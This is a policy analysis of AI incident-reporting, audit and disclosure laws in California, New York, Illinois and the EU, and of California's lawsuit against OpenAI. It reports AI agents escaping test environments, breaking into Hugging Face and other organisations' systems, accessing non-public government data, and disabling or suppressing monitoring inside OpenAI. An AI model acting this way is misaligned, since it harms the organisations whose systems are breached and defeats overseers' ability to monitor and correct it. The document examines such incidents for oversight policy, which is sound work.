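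The definition also has gaps because it requires conduct that could both get past security controls and compromise confidential information. An agent that destroyed a stranger's files without reading them might not be covered. OpenAI's federal proposal in September was broader on this point, covering agents that alter or destroy protected systems.

### When the companies knew and when the public found out

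Hugging Face noticed the attack on it and spoke up, so this best-known case gives an incomplete picture of how quickly incidents become public. Other incidents took longer to emerge or left fewer traces. The table sets out the main dates. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The date for the Australian government websites, which included a Medicare portal, comes from California's complaint against OpenAI, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Anadolu Agency's July report on Anthropic dates the earliest of that company's faulty evaluations to April. A dash means the date is not established.

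| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When authorities were told | When it became public, and through whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | – | 16 July, Hugging Face; 21 July, OpenAI |
| OpenAI models access non-public data on Australian government websites | June | – | – | By 16 November, when California described it in its complaint |
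| OpenAI agent leaves its test environment during training and reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes, according to the complaint | – | By 25 September, OpenAI |
| Claude models enter the systems of three outside organisations during Anthropic's tests | From April | – | – | 30 July, Anthropic |
| Agents escape containment at Meta | – | – | – | Within weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Meta |

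The column for authorities is empty. The companies may well have called the police or a national cybersecurity agency, and the organisations whose systems the agents entered may have too. But SB 53 was supposed to ensure that the government learns promptly of serious incidents, and the public can't tell whether that happened here.

The July case also shows that a reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does little if the company's monitoring fails. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. California says OpenAI missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. SB 53 contains no general duty to detect incidents, although a large developer's framework must explain how it identifies them.

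Even if the attack had been reportable, California's deadline would not have made it public sooner. If the clock had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report, two weeks after its own announcement. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July. A reporting duty might have mattered more for the Australian websites or the earliest of Anthropic's incidents, where months seem to have passed before any public account appeared.

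The next table applies each set of rules to the incidents with enough public detail. The three state laws share a column because they define an incident in almost the same words. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in effect, so the table shows how they would apply to a similar event in 2027. For Europe, the table uses the Code of Practice, whose five-day category includes serious cybersecurity breaches.

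| Incident | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI's proposed definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably not; deception is arguable | Probably, if the Code reaches an unreleased model | Yes |
| Australian government websites | No, on the known facts | Probably, depending on the model and the seriousness of the breach | Yes, if the models got past security controls |
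| Agent reaches an outside chatbot | Only if the agent used deception and the risk test is met | Doubtful | Probably not; no known threat to confidential information |
| Anthropic's three organisations | No, on the known facts | Probably, with the same doubts as for Australia | Yes, if confidential information was at risk |

The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois don't apply to an event that falls outside the definition. Legislators in those states copied California's categories before anyone had seen them applied to a case like this one. New York may be able to respond sooner than California because its new office has the power to make rules.

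The entries in the European column depend heavily on how the AI Office treats models that a company has not put on the market. The AI Act regulates providers that offer models in the EU, and the Code expects them to manage risks throughout a model's life. These rules do not clearly cover a research model that never leaves the developer's computers. If an earlier version of a commercial model caused the breach, the case for reporting it would be much stronger.

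### Models used only inside the company

Most of the incidents in the table happened during testing or training, before customers had access to the models. Developers' disclosures about this stage are therefore important, but the public is entitled to very little of this information.

The part of a large developer's framework that covers internal use is public, subject to redactions, but the developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to Cal OES in confidence. Only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know may see them. A developer must summarize "any assessment" it makes, so one that made fewer assessments would have fewer to summarize, unless its framework committed it to a schedule.

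OpenAI has published some of this kind of information itself. In early October it reported that agents deployed within the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month later OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

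The October finding comes closer to SB 53's deception category than the attack on Hugging Face does. The agents were working inside the company, so OpenAI would have difficulty invoking the exception for tests. Whether the category applies would still depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had only been able to switch something off, and on whether this materially increased catastrophic risk. The law would keep any incident report OpenAI filed about the finding confidential, so outsiders may never learn whether it filed one.

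The best figure for how much a company does not disclose came from an investigation. OpenAI told the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the time California sued, it had publicly reported 27 such incidents, roughly a third of the total at most.

OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself, and they are not 80 successful attacks on other organisations. An agent that briefly reached the internet and did nothing more could presumably count as a loss of control. Some of the unpublished cases may have been trivial, but nobody outside OpenAI can check that. The company's public disclosures would not have revealed that the unpublished cases existed.

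### The Attorney General turns to older laws

By the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena for information. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states was also demanding transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

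California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws older than SB 53, but not SB 53 itself. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that endangers a community or a considerable number of people.

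Some of the complaint's allegations would also fit SB 53, including that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and made misleading statements about its safeguards. But to use SB 53's provisions on frameworks and false statements, the state would have to connect each failure to the published framework or to catastrophic risk, which has a very high threshold for harm. An unfair competition claim doesn't require that connection.

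The older laws also offer stronger remedies. When a large developer breaks its reporting duties or its own framework, SB 53 provides only for civil penalties. Under the older laws, Bonta is asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those laws carry smaller penalties, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if a court counted differently, for example by the number of people a misleading statement reached.

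OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep sharing information with the Attorney General (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The two sides describe the company's openness differently. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI points to the detailed technical and independent reports it has published about the attack. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can publish a lot about one incident while withholding details of many others.

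In the lawsuit, California is trying to hold OpenAI liable for assurances it gave the public about its testing. If the state wins, those assurances will have had legal force without any frontier AI law, even though supporters of mandates often treat voluntary statements as unenforceable. Companies may then decide it is safer to say less, which would strengthen the argument for prescribing what they must disclose.

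The case also offers little support to critics of mandates. A company that complies fully with SB 53 could still face a suit like this one, because the act leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact. The state also had to investigate for weeks to obtain a total that it could have had from the start under a broader reporting duty. The Carnegie Endowment report, published six days before the lawsuit, concluded that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

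### The first European requests

In the EU, the AI Office can demand information without first showing that a reportable incident has happened. It has issued its first binding requests since its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, the Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn the provider about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request.

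A comparable power would have been useful in California's dispute with OpenAI, where the main complaint is that the answers were incomplete. SB 53 does not expressly authorize Cal OES to question a developer about a report that lacks detail. Bonta had to use his general investigative powers, and he has now taken the dispute to court.

A request for information doesn't mean that the AI Office has found a violation, and four months is a short time to request documents, study them and reach a decision. European officials may learn a good deal from the answers about how developers test their models. But the answers go to the Office and not to the public, so outsiders will learn little from them unless the Office publishes its findings or takes action against a provider.

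## Whether reports change conduct, and who checks them

Publishing a report makes a model safer only if four things happen: the report is accurate, someone able to judge it reads it, that reader can reward or punish the company, and the company responds by reducing the risk. Even if each happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would happen only about 41% of the time.

This way of thinking about disclosure comes from research on other industries. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 transparency policies. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their argument that a disclosure works when it changes what readers do, which in turn changes what the company does. Poor information and loopholes often prevent that.

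Shen and colleagues make a similar argument about laws that require AI developers to describe their training data. They do not oppose transparency, and one of them, Bommasani, co-wrote the California Report.

### Where a report can fail

American food labels show how unreliable required information can be when nobody checks it. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Federal agencies later gave up random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

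A company may also have good reason to disclose too little. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and the likely penalty for not doing so is at most $2,500 per violation. Disclosing that a model was trained on copyrighted books could help an author win a far larger claim against the developer. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer might therefore rationally prefer to break the rule.

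Outsiders with access only to a finished model can rarely verify what went into its training. Safety reports are somewhat easier to check, because researchers can repeat some of the tests on a released model. They can't repeat tests run on a version without safeguards or on a model the company never releases.

An accurate report can still leave out what readers need to know. Under AB 2013, a developer must state whether its data includes personal information. People who want to know whether the developer used their own information would have to search the data, which no current policy allows. The frontier laws have a similar gap. They are meant to reduce catastrophic risk, but a transparency report only summarizes how a company assessed that risk against thresholds it chose itself. Readers can learn that a model passed the company's assessment, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

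The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider criticize disclosure mandates more broadly in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They argue that most people find the large volume of required information neither understandable nor useful. American home loans, for example, can involve 50 disclosure forms, but these have not stopped predatory lending.

This objection is weaker for frontier AI, because few ordinary customers would read a system card. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits that can interpret them for everyone else. The Midas Project interpreted disclosures in this way in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, but even a capable reader who finds a possible problem may only be able to publicize it.

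Customers have little power if every supplier has the same problem. For instance, it may be impossible to build a model that writes news well without training it on copyrighted text. And if no leading developer can reliably contain its agents, a business that needs a leading model can't punish one developer by switching to another.

Companies can also respond in ways that lawmakers didn't intend. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because producers were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could similarly protect itself by attaching the same broad warnings to every model, leaving readers unable to tell from the warnings which models were more dangerous.

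### What happened when water suppliers had to report

Researchers have measured the effects of mandatory reporting much more carefully for drinking water than for AI. In 1996 Congress required every American community water supplier to prepare a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of federal standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to customers, while smaller ones only had to publish it locally or provide it on request.

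Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They compared the change in violations at large suppliers with the change at small ones. An unrelated cause, such as better treatment equipment, should have reduced violations at the small suppliers too, so any additional fall among the large suppliers could reasonably count as an effect of mailing the reports.

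Before the rule, a large supplier in Massachusetts had a violation about once every two years. Bennear and Olmstead found in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality* that mailing the reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. A typical large supplier would then have gone roughly three to three and a half years between violations.

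Small suppliers also had to prepare a report, so the Massachusetts study measures the effect of delivering reports to people's homes, not the effect of writing them. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in the national study *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, used data from 1990 to 2001 to match suppliers with similar characteristics and records. By contrast, they found that disclosure itself reduced health violations by around 33% and that the effect lasted at least four years. The evidence for an extra benefit from mailing reports or posting them online was less robust.

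The researchers also changed their minds about why disclosure worked. After the Massachusetts study, they thought suppliers were probably responding to political pressure from customers or anticipating it. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything, since suppliers already had to monitor their water and report violations to the state. But in the national data, the effect did not vary with customers' demographics or political affiliation, as it might have if customer pressure were the cause. Baker and colleagues now think it more likely that preparing the reports led suppliers to find and fix problems, though they had no data on what suppliers did internally.

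This disagreement matters for AI policy. If outside pressure reduced the violations, California's confidential summaries of risks from internal use will probably achieve little, because hardly anyone will see them. But if suppliers improved because they learned from their own reports, requiring developers to test models and record the results could help even if the public never reads them.

The data have weaknesses too. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the Environmental Protection Agency. Earlier research found suppliers choosing their samples to avoid detecting violations, and the national study could not check for this. Some of the recorded improvement may therefore not reflect cleaner water. The Transparency Policy Project adds that the reports themselves improved little over the years in scope, quality or use.

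Even if the full effect was real, it carries over to AI only in part. Water suppliers measure contaminants against about 90 government limits, which regulators already enforce, and must disclose every violation in their yearly report. The people who receive the report also drink the water. A frontier developer sets its own thresholds, doesn't have to list its breaches, and could harm people who have never used its models. Bennear and Olmstead describe disclosure as a complement to existing pollution controls, not a replacement. Their results are much stronger evidence for reporting duties where there is already a standard to enforce than where there is none.

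### Who hires the auditor

Outside checks can make reports more reliable, but their value depends on who appoints the checkers and what they may see.

| Check | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the checker may see | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The company | Unredacted documents and other necessary material, under the company's security rules | A summary and a redacted report |
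| California SB 813, from 2028 | The company, if it wants an assessment; the state decides which organisations to designate | Whatever the company agrees to show | The state's criteria, but not necessarily any company's results |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | The company that commissions the audit | Whatever the parties agree, within the act's rules | A register of auditors; the audit report goes to the company |
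| Illinois whistleblower channels | No one; employees come forward themselves | What they learn at work | Nothing automatically |
| Bans on false statements | The state, through its Attorney General | What an investigation uncovers | Court filings, if the state sues |
| Embedded evaluators, pledged in September 2026 | Depends on the company's terms | Depends on the company's terms | Depends on the company's terms |

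In Illinois, the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings, but an auditor who hopes to win next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The company has a reason to prefer a lenient auditor, because a report that describes a material deviation from its framework gives the Attorney General evidence for a penalty.

The Illinois General Assembly included some protections against weak audits. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The report must name the staff involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, explain the method and carry the lead auditor's signature. These disclosures make a careless audit easier to spot, at least for readers who know what a careful one involves.

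State officials will not automatically see the whole report. The act provides for redacted copies, even when officials ask for access, although the National Law Review says that full reports go to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Attorney General could presumably demand the full version in an investigation, since the company must keep it for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

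The act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Companies must start hiring auditors on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers if that is later. The first public reports could therefore arrive well into 2028 or later.

### California's list of approved checkers

Illinois will require audits without first establishing who is qualified to do them. California, by contrast, has passed two laws about the people who check AI systems but does not require any frontier developer to hire one.

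SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up a process for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028 (text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must show their qualifications and describe their proposed methods. The agency will consider whether they have enough technical expertise and are independent of the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending an organisation for reasons such as conflicts of interest or misrepresentations in its audit reports.

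A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. Each year it must report its standards, methods and funding to the agency and the legislature, but it doesn't have to report how particular companies performed.

Companies may still have a reason to pay for an assessment. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company was audited under one of the act's standards is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. This gives careful companies some benefit, but it may also attract companies that mainly want something to show a court and might prefer an easy audit to a thorough one.

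The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

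An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit and a general rule against conflicts of interest. If there is no separate waiting period, an auditor could sign a favourable report and start work for the company days later. The general rule might cover a job arranged beforehand, but the arrangement would be hard to prove.

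The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed AB 1405 as drafted. According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarizes public meetings, the Chamber's representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that the bill was premature because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that a register without clear standards would encourage questionable audits and breed distrust. The Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses rely on.

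Both arguments have some force. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing whether those tests were good, much as a financial auditor can trace a payment without judging whether it was wise. But financial auditors also apply accounting rules that their clients didn't write. An AI auditor in Illinois will mostly apply the company's own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could easily get an excellent report.

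### Employees and false statements

Employees may know about problems that an annual audit would miss. The Illinois Senate's version of SB 315 protects the same kind of safety staff as California's law when they tell the state, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also protects them when they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act by the developer.

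Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. An employee who uses it gets monthly updates on the company's investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except for any officer or director the employee has accused of wrongdoing. This could make it harder for executives to claim later that nobody told them about a problem. But in a safety team of five, the details of a complaint may reveal who wrote it.

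These protections may not cover an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw while working on something else, though the state's general Whistleblower Act could still apply. Davis Wright Tremaine says the whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, while the National Law Review says 2028. The Senate text sets no later date for them, which supports the 2027 date.

Reports from employees also make the bans on false statements easier to enforce. The Illinois act bans false claims by large developers about following their frameworks, and materially misleading statements by any frontier developer about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. If a developer says "we completed all required tests", the employee who was supposed to run them can tell whether that is true, while an outsider can't. The Attorney General would still have to show that the statement was material and overcome the exception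 for reasonable statements made in good faith.

### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to admitting them whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month.

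Embedded evaluators could see things that the other checks miss, such as how a company handles a model before its release or how often its agents escape a test environment. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's monitoring records could have known about the many losses of control that the company had not disclosed before California sued it.

However, these commitments are voluntary, and no law yet determines what the evaluators may see or publish. A company could withdraw the evaluators' access just when they found something serious. The evaluators would be much more independent if they could publish their conclusions without the company's approval and if someone else paid them. A promise to tell the public whenever a company restricted their access would also help.

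Even an outside investigation can depend heavily on help from the company being investigated. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined what OpenAI's agents had done. METR used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR analysed the incident with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

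This does not show that METR's findings were biased, and its finding that about 700 agents had joined the attack was unflattering to OpenAI. But few nonprofits could easily pay such a bill. A public fund, financed by a levy on developers but not controlled by them, would let investigators do similar work without asking the company for help.

### A power to block releases

Under the three state laws, a developer could publish an accurate report, pass its audit and still release a model that its own safety staff considered dangerous, if its framework allowed the release. Some people therefore think reporting is too weak without an authority that can block releases.

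They argue that competition discourages delays just as it discourages disclosure, and that a public authority could hold every developer to the same rule. Publicity may also come too late, because a company that corrects a misleading report after release can't recall model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. A common proposal would have independent auditors test each model against an outside standard before release and let a regulator block any model that fails. In its 2026 policy paper, Anthropic called for a power to block dangerous releases.

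The EU's AI Office can already order a provider to withdraw a model from the market. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the bill would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. The department's power would be for emergencies, so companies would not need permission for every release.

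Opponents of a blocking power reply that there is no agreed standard for deciding which models to block. Developers use different tests and choose their own thresholds, and experts disagree about how strongly a worrying test result indicates real-world danger. A regulator without a standard might approve whatever the companies recommended, or block models on little more than suspicion. The Chamber of Commerce's objection to registering auditors applies even more strongly to a blocking power, because a wrong decision could keep a useful product off the market.

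Whether a regulator blocks the right models depends heavily on the quality of the tests. Suppose that one in every 50 new models is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but also flags 10% of the safe ones. If the regulator blocked every flagged model, it would block an average of 0.9 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones out of every 50, so about 84% of the blocked models would be safe.

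The policy would do more good than harm, terrible as it sounds, if releasing a dangerous model harmed society more than 5.4 times as much as wrongly blocking a safe one (4.9 ÷ 0.9). The ratio could be far higher when the possible harm is a catastrophe and wrongly blocking a model only delays it by a few months. The test's errors are therefore not a decisive objection to the policy. A more serious problem is that nobody knows the real figures, including how many models are dangerous or how many of those the current tests would miss.

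Supporters of a blocking power answer that other industries, usually citing aviation, didn't have mature safety science when regulation began, and that strict requirements pushed companies to develop it. But aviation regulators could learn from crashes, which were tragic but limited, and compare accident rates over many flights. Frontier AI regulators could calculate a comparable rate only after many catastrophes, which they hope to prevent.

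A narrower rule could prohibit companies from releasing a model in breach of their own frameworks, which would not require a common standard. A large developer that does this in California already risks a fine afterwards, and one in Illinois will from 2028. Illinois's audits could not enforce a ban because they happen once a year, not before each release, so lawmakers would need a faster check. The rule would also give companies more reason to write weak frameworks, since any demanding promise could block a profitable release.

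## Trade secrets, security and the cost of compliance

Whether a reporting duty exposes proprietary work depends on what a company must disclose and who can read it. California's SB 53 keeps most commercially valuable information out of the reports. It protects much of the rest by letting companies redact what they publish and by keeping their filings with the state confidential. But a company could also use these protections to hide embarrassing facts that would not help anyone copy or attack its models.

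### What companies have to reveal

Competitors and attackers would find different kinds of information useful:

| Information | What California requires | Use to a competitor | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and restrictions | Publish with each new model | Very little, since companies advertise this | Very little |
| Results of catastrophic-risk tests | Publish a summary (large developers) | Some, as a sign of what the model can do | Some, as a sign of whether misuse is worth trying |
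| Safeguards | Describe the approach in the framework (large developers) | Some, if the method is new | High, if the description is specific |
| Security of unreleased weights | Describe the approach in the framework (large developers) | Little | High, if the description is specific |
| Training data | Nothing under SB 53; a general summary under a separate law, AB 2013 | Potentially high | Usually little |
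| Model architecture and training methods | Nothing under SB 53 | High | Usually little |

The trade-secret objection is strongest against AB 2013, which concerns training data. The security objection is the stronger one against SB 53, because a careless description of a safeguard could show someone how to get around it.

Test results are harder to classify. If a company reports that its model is unusually good at planning virology experiments, competitors learn that this is possible and may guess what training produced it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model behave as intended. These techniques reduce risk, so other developers should arguably know about them, but they also improve the product.

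### How redaction works

SB 53 mostly asks for general descriptions and summaries, so many sensitive details never have to appear at all.

The developer may remove a sensitive passage from the published version when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The statute, which AGORA reproduces, does not list damage to the company's reputation as a reason. A developer that removes a passage must describe what kind of passage it was and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

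The developer must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction was justified. But the developer doesn't need permission to redact, and the act gives readers no procedure for challenging a redaction.

These rules cover only documents the developer publishes, not the incident reports and internal-use summaries it files with California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The legislature exempted those filings, along with whistleblower reports, from the public-records law because releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

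Cal OES and the Attorney General can still share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. The act contains no similar permission for internal-use summaries. This distinction is sensible because an incident report can consist of a date and a few plain sentences, while a summary of internal risks may describe a model that competitors don't know exists.

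New York and Illinois also keep these filings confidential, and Illinois allows redactions in audit reports as well. The EU relies less on redaction because most of the detail goes only to the AI Office.

California's redaction rules unintentionally encourage vague writing, because a developer must explain removing a specific paragraph but not writing a vague one in the first place. A cautious lawyer will usually prefer the vague paragraph, and readers then have no way of knowing that anything is missing.

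### Giving different readers different detail

Kolt and colleagues propose choosing more deliberately which readers receive which information. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the proposal partly reflects a developer's view of what companies could accept. Governments would receive everything, including details of current and upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards, but not about how a company built its model. An incident report for these readers would describe the hazardous use without giving the model's architecture, training methods, computing power or data.

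Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to join and prevent free-riding. Kolt and colleagues also suggest removing the company's name from damaging reports before competitors and experts see them, though readers may be able to guess it from the tests described. Governments would normally know which company had reported.

Under this proposal, a company would share its safety test results with competitors, though many opponents of SB 53 wanted to keep such results confidential. The proposal treats a model's design as the valuable secret and knowledge of its dangers as something the industry should share. That seems right for most safety information, but the two are sometimes hard to separate. In the paper's list for biology, a general evaluation of a model's scientific abilities goes only to governments, while the results of tests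 for dangerous biological abilities also go to competitors. A test of how well a model designs experiments could belong to either group.

For the proposal to work, government officials would also have to keep the information secure, understand it, have the authority and resources to act on it, and be independent enough to do so impartially. Kolt and colleagues accept that building this capacity will take significant time and talent. They suggest sending different reports to different agencies, such as reports on biological risks to a biosecurity agency, so that a leak from one agency would expose less.

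Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, applies the same idea to an earlier stage. Before a large training run, a company could disclose when it will start and finish, how much computing power and what kinds of data it will use, and how capable the company expects the model to be. Officials could check these figures against one another. For example, if a company announced a run of 10^26 operations on chips that could finish it in 39 days, but expected it to last 120 days, an official could ask whether the true total was three times as large.

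Security is the clearest case for giving the public and the government different versions of the same disclosure. A company could say publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government which of RAND's five security levels it has reached and how. Belfield finds commercial information harder to divide. Competitors can use training dates to infer when a company will release its next model, and computing power to infer its costs, but the same facts would help schools, employers and safety testers prepare. Belfield says these harms and benefits need to be weighed but doesn't say which should prevail.

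He also warns that competitors who exchange sensitive information privately may raise competition law concerns. Sending the information through a government or another third party could reduce the problem, and would fit the system Kolt and colleagues propose.

The three state laws don't require a company to report on a training run before it begins. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) recommends that developers share early signs of a dangerous capability when they first identify them, before deployment. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues list what to disclose about the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of models already in use inside a company. They intend the list for both public system cards and private reports under the state and EU rules, so a company could use it to decide what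 belongs in each.

### One biological-risk test, several readers

Suppose a large developer wants to know whether its new model would help people with some training in biology plan how to produce a dangerous pathogen. It recruits 60 volunteers. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use a version of the model without safeguards. Six of the 30 people in the first group produce a workable plan, compared with nine in the second.

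Under the company's framework, a model is dangerous if it doubles the success rate. This model raised the rate by only 50%, so the company releases it with a filter for dangerous biology questions. In a separate test, the filter missed 40 of 2,000 dangerous requests, and most of those 40 used similar phrasing.

| Information | The public | California officials, without an investigation | Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Readers proposed by Kolt and colleagues |
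|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company ran the test, and the model stayed below the threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Governments, participating developers, experts |
| Six of 30 succeeded without the model, nine of 30 with it | Only if the company includes it | Same as the public | Yes | Governments, participating developers, experts |
| How the company designed and scored the test | In outline at most | Same as the public | Yes, if the audit needs it | Governments, participating developers, experts |
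| The phrasing that gets past the filter | No | No | Yes, if the audit needs it | Perhaps only some government agencies |
| The biology papers used in training | At most a general summary, under AB 2013 | Same as the public | Yes, if the audit needs it | Governments only |

California officials would normally learn no more about this test than the public does. SB 53 doesn't require the company to file a full version of its transparency report with the state. Cal OES would receive a confidential summary only if the company had also assessed the risks of using the model internally. The Attorney General could seek the unpublished details in an investigation, and the EU's AI Office could demand them without one.

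The public summary could be accurate and still mislead. Because the groups are so small, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from about 0.6 to 3.7, so the test can't rule out that the model more than triples the success rate. A statistician who knew the two counts could work this out quickly, but a reader told only that "the model stayed below our threshold" could not.

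The counts would be of almost no use to a competitor or a terrorist. The phrasing that defeats the filter would be very useful to a terrorist, but the public can judge the company's decision without it, so readers would lose little if the company withheld it. The law's weakness in this example is that the company may also withhold harmless details such as the counts.

A company could also cite public safety as a reason to leave out the counts, since almost anything about a biological-weapons test sounds dangerous. Officials could object only if they knew what was missing, but the company keeps the full text, and the people most likely to recognize an unjustified redaction are the employees who ran the test. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a violation to the Attorney General, and a company that redacted too much could face a penalty for failing to publish a compliant document.

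A legislature could reduce this problem by listing a few facts that companies may not redact without an official's agreement, such as the number of participants, the result and the threshold. Companies could still protect their methods. Officials could also compare a sample of redacted reports with the originals, though they would need staff who understood the originals and a secure place to read them.

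### xAI's lawsuit over training data

xAI sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, objecting that it would force the company to disclose proprietary information. The law requires summaries of training data that cover subjects such as the data's sources and intellectual-property status.

xAI argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In its view, publishing details would destroy that value, so the state was taking its property in breach of the Fifth Amendment. It also claimed that the law compelled speech, contrary to the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow. According to LawAI, other developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had already published their summaries. Their doing so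 doesn't refute xAI's argument, because a summary can be general enough to reveal no trade secrets.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He accepted that datasets, and details about them, could hypothetically be trade secrets. But Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that xAI had described its secrets only in "generalized, abstract" terms. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that the courts above him require a company to identify a secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in its field.

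On the speech claim, Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to directly advance a substantial public interest and be reasonably well tailored to it. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. That test requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, though not a likelihood (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026). He did not decide whether AB 2013 is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). They had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI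 companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

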